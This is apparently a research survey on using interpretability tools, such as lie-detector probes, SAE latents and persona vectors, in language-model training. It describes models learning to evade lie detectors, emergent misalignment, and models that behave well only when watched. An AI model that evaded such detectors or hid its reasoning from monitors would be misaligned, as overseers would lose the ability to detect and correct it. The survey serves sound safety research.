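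The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth. With β = 0.5, the odds of the lie therefore grow about 7-fold, so a rare lie stays rare. With β = 0.05, they grow almost 500 million-fold, and even an extremely rare kind of lie can become the usual answer. The experiments fit this pattern. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while values of β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

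At the weakest penalty, β = 0.001, every answer followed a template that opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then filled in a few words from the background. Using a fixed model for the readings doesn't prevent this failure, in which the model writing the answers finds wording that the detector misjudges and uses it everywhere. Anyone reading the answers would notice the template. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were fluent and varied, so evasion would be harder to notice.

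Evasion was often incomplete. Many lies from the model that lied 93% of the time scored just below the detector's threshold, but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but would also have caused more false alarms. A developer could therefore treat a cluster of scores just below the threshold as a warning sign.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model produced honest models only if the detector caught more than about 60% of lies. Improving the reward model by giving it exact values instead of noisy preferences raised that threshold to about 75%. They also expect larger models to learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. But detectors also improve with scale, from an AUC of 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

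The recall of 0.56 in *Features as Rewards* looks dangerously low by these standards, but a missed false claim there earned nothing, whereas a missed lie in Cundy and Gleave's experiment earned the highest reward. A developer who combined probe rewards with ordinary preference training might be closer to Cundy and Gleave's case, because human raters sometimes reward falsehoods. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed pairs, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, and a separate detector kept out of training. Their evidence comes from one dataset labelled by an artificial rule, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other settings.

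### Reward models built on SAE latents

Another possibility is to build the reward from SAE latents, so that people can see what earns it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a pretrained SAE inside a reward model and trains the result on ordinary preference pairs. *SparseRM* (2025) selects latents related to human preferences and trains a small scoring layer on them. In both designs, a score can be traced to particular latents. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives the general formula

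reward ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + constant

where w is the direction that the reward model uses for its score, and zᵢ and dᵢ are the reading and decoder direction of latent i. If a latent for apologies has a reading of 3 and w·d is 0.2, apologising adds 0.6 to the reward. A developer who thinks this undeserved can remove the term.

Such a breakdown may not show what the score depends on. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into contributions from the parts of each layer, then replaced each part's output and measured how the score changed. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so larger contributions did not predict larger effects. The test covered parts of layers rather than latents, but a latent from a middle layer has the same problem because later layers process it further.

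Latents also made a weaker detector than an ordinary probe, as in the earlier comparisons. Cundy and Gleave built a second lie detector from 1,598 latents whose labels mentioned lying or deceit. Its AUC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the detector on the raw activations, and it still did clearly worse when both had only 300 labelled examples. Honesty depended sharply on the detector's quality in their main experiment, so a developer who used the latents would give up a good deal of safety for a reward that is easier to inspect.

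For some faults, a developer can avoid rewarding a reading at all. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes unwanted directions from a reward model's activations. For a direction u of length 1, this replaces h with

h − (u·h)u

so that the score no longer depends on the component along u. The method reduced biases related to an answer's length, its expressions of uncertainty and its position in a comparison. Other faults did not correspond to a single direction, so it worked less well on them. Where it does work, it differs from a penalty such as λS in what it encourages. The penalty rewards the writer for pushing the reading ever lower, while deleting the direction makes that reading irrelevant to the score.

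## Shaping training without maximising a reading, and the dispute over it

Deleting a direction can also be useful in the model being trained. In this and the other methods below, the loss still comes mainly from ordinary training data, and the feature only limits or redirects what the model learns from that data. None of these methods rewards pushing a reading ever lower, so training puts less pressure on the model to produce a misleading one.

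Researchers have tested most of these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. The aim is for the model to learn the narrow task without the general misbehaviour. The test is demanding because the narrow task is itself a kind of misbehaviour.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It starts from a unit vector u that a researcher has linked to an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method deletes the component along u from every activation at a chosen layer, as in the reward models above. The deleted component can't affect later layers, so strengthening the concept along u at that layer doesn't lower the loss. After training, the model runs without the deletion. Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenth as many misaligned answers,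 without worse performance on the fine-tuning task. Nanda, a co-author, has since said more cautiously that the method seems to work somewhat.

The direction u may cover only part of the concept. Suppose later layers respond to the concept along v = 0.8u + 0.6w, where w is at right angles to u. Removing u leaves the part along w. A push along w has 0.6 times the effect of an equal push along v, so training can produce the same effect by pushing 1.67 times as far along w. If u has nothing to do with the concept, the method gives no protection, and the model has to learn its task without whatever information u carries.

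### Adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite operation in 2025, also to keep a model from learning a bad trait. They add the trait's direction, which they call a persona vector, to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data.

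Suppose the training data are easiest to fit if activations move 5 units along an "evil" direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that shift. If the developer adds a vector that supplies all 5 units during training and removes it afterwards, the weights don't need to produce the shift, and the finished model doesn't have it. If the vector supplies only 3 units, the weights learn the other 2. If the vector points in the wrong direction, the weights still learn all 5. They may also learn to cancel the vector, which leaves the finished model with a shift opposite to it.

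Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently. To get the evil vector, they had a model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, kept the questions on which both prompts produced the intended behaviour, and took the difference between the average activations. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on three kinds of bad advice. They also tried a method that uses no direction and instead mixes in 5% ordinary training examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, from one run each.

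| Training data | General questions: no defence | Persona vector | Mixed data | Narrow task: no defence | Persona vector | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

The persona vector reduced general misalignment by 97% on average, but on three of the four datasets it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow task. That may be because bad legal or medical advice is partly "evil" in the sense the vector captures. On harmless tasks, such as answering questions in Faroese, the method did no damage and sometimes helped.

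Adding the evil vector during training failed badly in reinforcement learning. Training a smaller model on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 66% to 91% without the vector, but accuracy fell to 38% when the vector was added at the same strength as before. At a fifth of that strength, the model learned nothing. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own solutions while the vector distorts its activations, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the text is fixed.

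Mixing in selected data reduced misalignment almost as much (94%) without harming performance on the narrow task. Mixing in randomly chosen data didn't hurt reinforcement learning either. A developer therefore has to show that a method based on internal features works better than choosing training data carefully, which needs no interpretability tool.

### Limiting the change in chosen latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, limit how far fine-tuning can move a few SAE latents. They first made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They then chose the latents in three steps:

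1. Compare average readings in the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts, and keep the latents that changed most.
2. Steer with each latent. Keep it if it makes the original model misbehave and, in reverse, makes the misaligned model behave better.
3. Measure how strong an effect each latent can have before too many answers become incoherent, and keep the best 20.

Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those latents. For a latent that had risen in the misaligned model, the penalty is

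λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z₀ is the original model's reading on the same token and λ sets the strength. For latents that had fallen, the penalty applies to decreases instead. A latent that stays at its original reading costs nothing, so the penalty gives no reason to push it further.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to general prompts were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one reduced misalignment to about 3% with little extra incoherence. Penalising the same latents on six other kinds of training data reduced misalignment by 93% on average, raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered success at the narrow task by 4%. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen in step 1 alone, gave partial protection at best. The method also did better than persona vectors in this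 comparison, which did not include mixing in selected data.

These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations:

- The latents had changed their meaning as the model changed.
- The 20 latents covered only some of the directions that lead to misalignment.
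- Later layers had learned to work around the penalty.

Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, so the model didn't need to change them to get round the penalty. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, for each token the misaligned model wrote, eliminated the misalignment, so the cause must already be present at that layer. When the researchers repeated their search on the misaligned model, they found new latents that could steer its behaviour, and penalising these along with the old ones kept misalignment lower. This is good evidence for incomplete coverage. The evidence that the latents kept their meaning is weaker, because it is mainly that the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which doesn't rule out feature drift.

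Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, penalise drift for another purpose, to stop a model from forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. They define a latent's drift d as the average size of the change in its reading, and give each latent a score m from 0 to 1 for how much the new task uses it. The version that keeps no old data adds two terms to the loss, each averaged over all latents:

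- protect: (1 − m) × max(0, d − ε)²
- guide: max(0, mδ − d)²

The protect term penalises a latent only when it drifts by more than ε. If ε is 0.1 and m is 0, a drift of 0.08 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.3 adds 0.04. The guide term requires latents that the task uses to move by a minimum amount, so the model can't avoid the penalty by learning nothing.

After Gemma-2 9B had learned eight tasks in sequence, its average score was 0.38 without protection and 0.54 with this penalty. An established method that protects individual weights reached 0.52, a difference from the penalty's score that is within the variation between runs. Ning and colleagues raised the score to 0.56 by storing some activations from earlier tasks and penalising changes in how the SAE encoded them. On a set of ten biomedical tasks, their method reached 0.62, compared with 0.48 without protection.

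This use requires less of an SAE than blocking misalignment does, because the latents don't need labels, but the dictionary must still cover most of what the activations contain. Otherwise, the model could change a good deal without any penalty. The public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B explained only about 57% of the variance on the researchers' data, so they trained one that explained about 90%. If a scoring error makes m high for a latent that an earlier task also needs, the guide term can force that latent to move.

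### Goodfire and gradient descent

In February 2026, Goodfire proposed a more general approach, which it calls intentional design. A text normally teaches a model several things at once. For example, arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech teach it both arithmetic and talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to choose among these lessons. To estimate what a text would teach, it computes for each latent

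average over tokens of zᵢ (dᵢ·g)

where zᵢ is the latent's reading, dᵢ its direction, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The labels of the latents with large values then give a rough description of the lesson.

Goodfire reports that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns pirate speech in other ways. The training texts still contain pirate speech, so any other change that helps predict it will lower the loss. Goodfire's principle is therefore not to work against gradient descent.

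Adding a persona vector for pirate speech would fit this principle well, because the vector would already help predict the pirate words and leave less for the weights to learn. Concept ablation would probably fail if every text required pirate speech. It has a better chance against emergent misalignment because the model can fit bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in general. As Nanda argued about probes, an intervention only has to be harder to get round than the desired behaviour is to learn. That can still be difficult to achieve. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment does.

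Goodfire says that some algorithms allow selective learning, and it names preventative steering and concept ablation among its inspirations. But it gives no algorithm or results for the pirate example. It also says that perhaps the hardest problem is that the meaning of a model's components changes during training. In March 2026, two Goodfire researchers discussed a shift from SAEs to the geometric structure of activations in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, so the company may not keep using latents as its units.

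### The "most forbidden technique"

The strongest objection to all this comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train an AI only on its output, and not on what a monitoring tool shows about how it produced that output. If they train on what the tool shows, the AI learns to evade the tool, and they lose their view of its reasoning when they need it most.

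Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, thinks this argument is right for language models, unless interpretability becomes so good that no bad thought can escape detection. But he thinks it might fail for a system like the human brain, which in his view stores beliefs and desires separately. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an unpleasant signal, which changes what we want but not directly what we believe. Training such a system would then have no gradient that makes its beliefs harder to read.

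Byrnes later added the qualification that if the system happens to produce a deceptive plan that escapes detection, the reward will still make it repeat that plan. Rewards from a probe on a fixed model have much the same weakness.

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, critics applied Mowshowitz's argument to intentional design. One participant asked whether it mattered that Goodfire selects parts of the gradient instead of penalising bad thoughts. Another replied that it would matter only if people could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the selection pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

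The longer training runs by Ustaomeroglu and Qu support this criticism, since misalignment returned through latents outside the chosen set. But they also count against the stronger claim that such training destroys the tool, because the same search with the same SAE found new latents in the changed model. The researchers knew from the model's answers that it was misaligned, though, and a developer might not know this about a model that behaves well whenever someone is watching.

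### Using a tool for training or for testing

Many critics want to keep interpretability as a test set, a check that plays no part in training. Goodfire associates this plan with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A simple calculation shows what a developer would lose by using interpretability in training instead.

Suppose that training produces a good model 50% of the time, a bad model that the tool catches 40% of the time, and a bad model that the tool misses 10% of the time. A developer who only tests will discard any model that the tool catches and train again. The model that eventually passes is bad with probability

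0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 17%

Now suppose the developer trains against the tool, and every finished model passes. Of the bad models that the tool would have caught, three quarters become good and one quarter stay bad but escape detection. Training cuts the overall share of bad models from 50% to 20%, but the developer would have done slightly better by testing instead. With these numbers, training beats testing only if it turns more than five in six of the detectable bad models into good ones.

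The calculation assumes that the developer can afford to start again, which takes 1.67 training runs on average, and actually does so. A developer who instead keeps adjusting a model the tool has flagged until it passes is also optimising against the tool, though more slowly.

Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs fast tools, such as SAEs, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. If a second tool catches half of the bad models that pass the first, the final risk falls from 20% to about 11% with training and from 17% to 9% with testing alone. But if models that have learned to evade the first tool are also good at evading the second, so that it catches only a fifth of them, the risk with training is about 14%.

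How much a second tool helps depends on whether its errors differ from those of the first. Two linear probes fitted on the same labels are a poor choice, because they share any mistakes in the labels and one shift in the activations can lower both readings. Goodfire concedes that its proposal has a similar limit, because the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent information.

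### Refitting and the severity of the behaviour

Mowshowitz's argument also assumes that developers can't repair the tool after training. For linear probes and short runs, this looks too pessimistic, since newly fitted probes still worked after the harmfulness and honesty experiments described earlier. But refitting requires reliable labels, and developers can get these much more easily for harmful instructions than for a model's hidden intentions.

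How much a developer loses if the tool fails depends on the behaviour being trained. People can check factual claims without looking inside the model, as Prasad and colleagues did with web searches when they trained against false claims. If a probe used to make a model's code tidier stops working, reviewers can still read the code. But a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested may give the same answers as an honest one, so its activations may be the only way to tell them apart. The argument for leaving a tool out of training is therefore strongest for deception and scheming. Nanda makes a similar distinction, though he adds that training against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, might make deception in general harder to detect.

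In his February 2026 post, Nanda argues that researchers should find out how serious these risks are. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test set yet, because he knows of no lie detector he would trust. This weakens the case for protecting today's detectors, but not the case for protecting better ones later.

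Nanda doesn't expect frontier developers to adopt these methods soon, because changing their training systems would be a lot of trouble for an uncertain gain. A researcher commenting on his post estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying to build. Adoption therefore depends more on whether the methods help a lot than on whether developers can implement them. One critic worried that developers would adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it makes models hide their reasoning.

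Goodfire says that its proposed safeguards are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before they were used in a frontier training run, but it does not set out a detailed policy with a test that the methods must pass. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes firmer conditions, under which a company that trains a model using interpretability tools would have to evaluate the version from before that training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. Outsiders could then use the older version to look for problems that the training had hidden, but they would learn nothing about problems that arose during the training itself.
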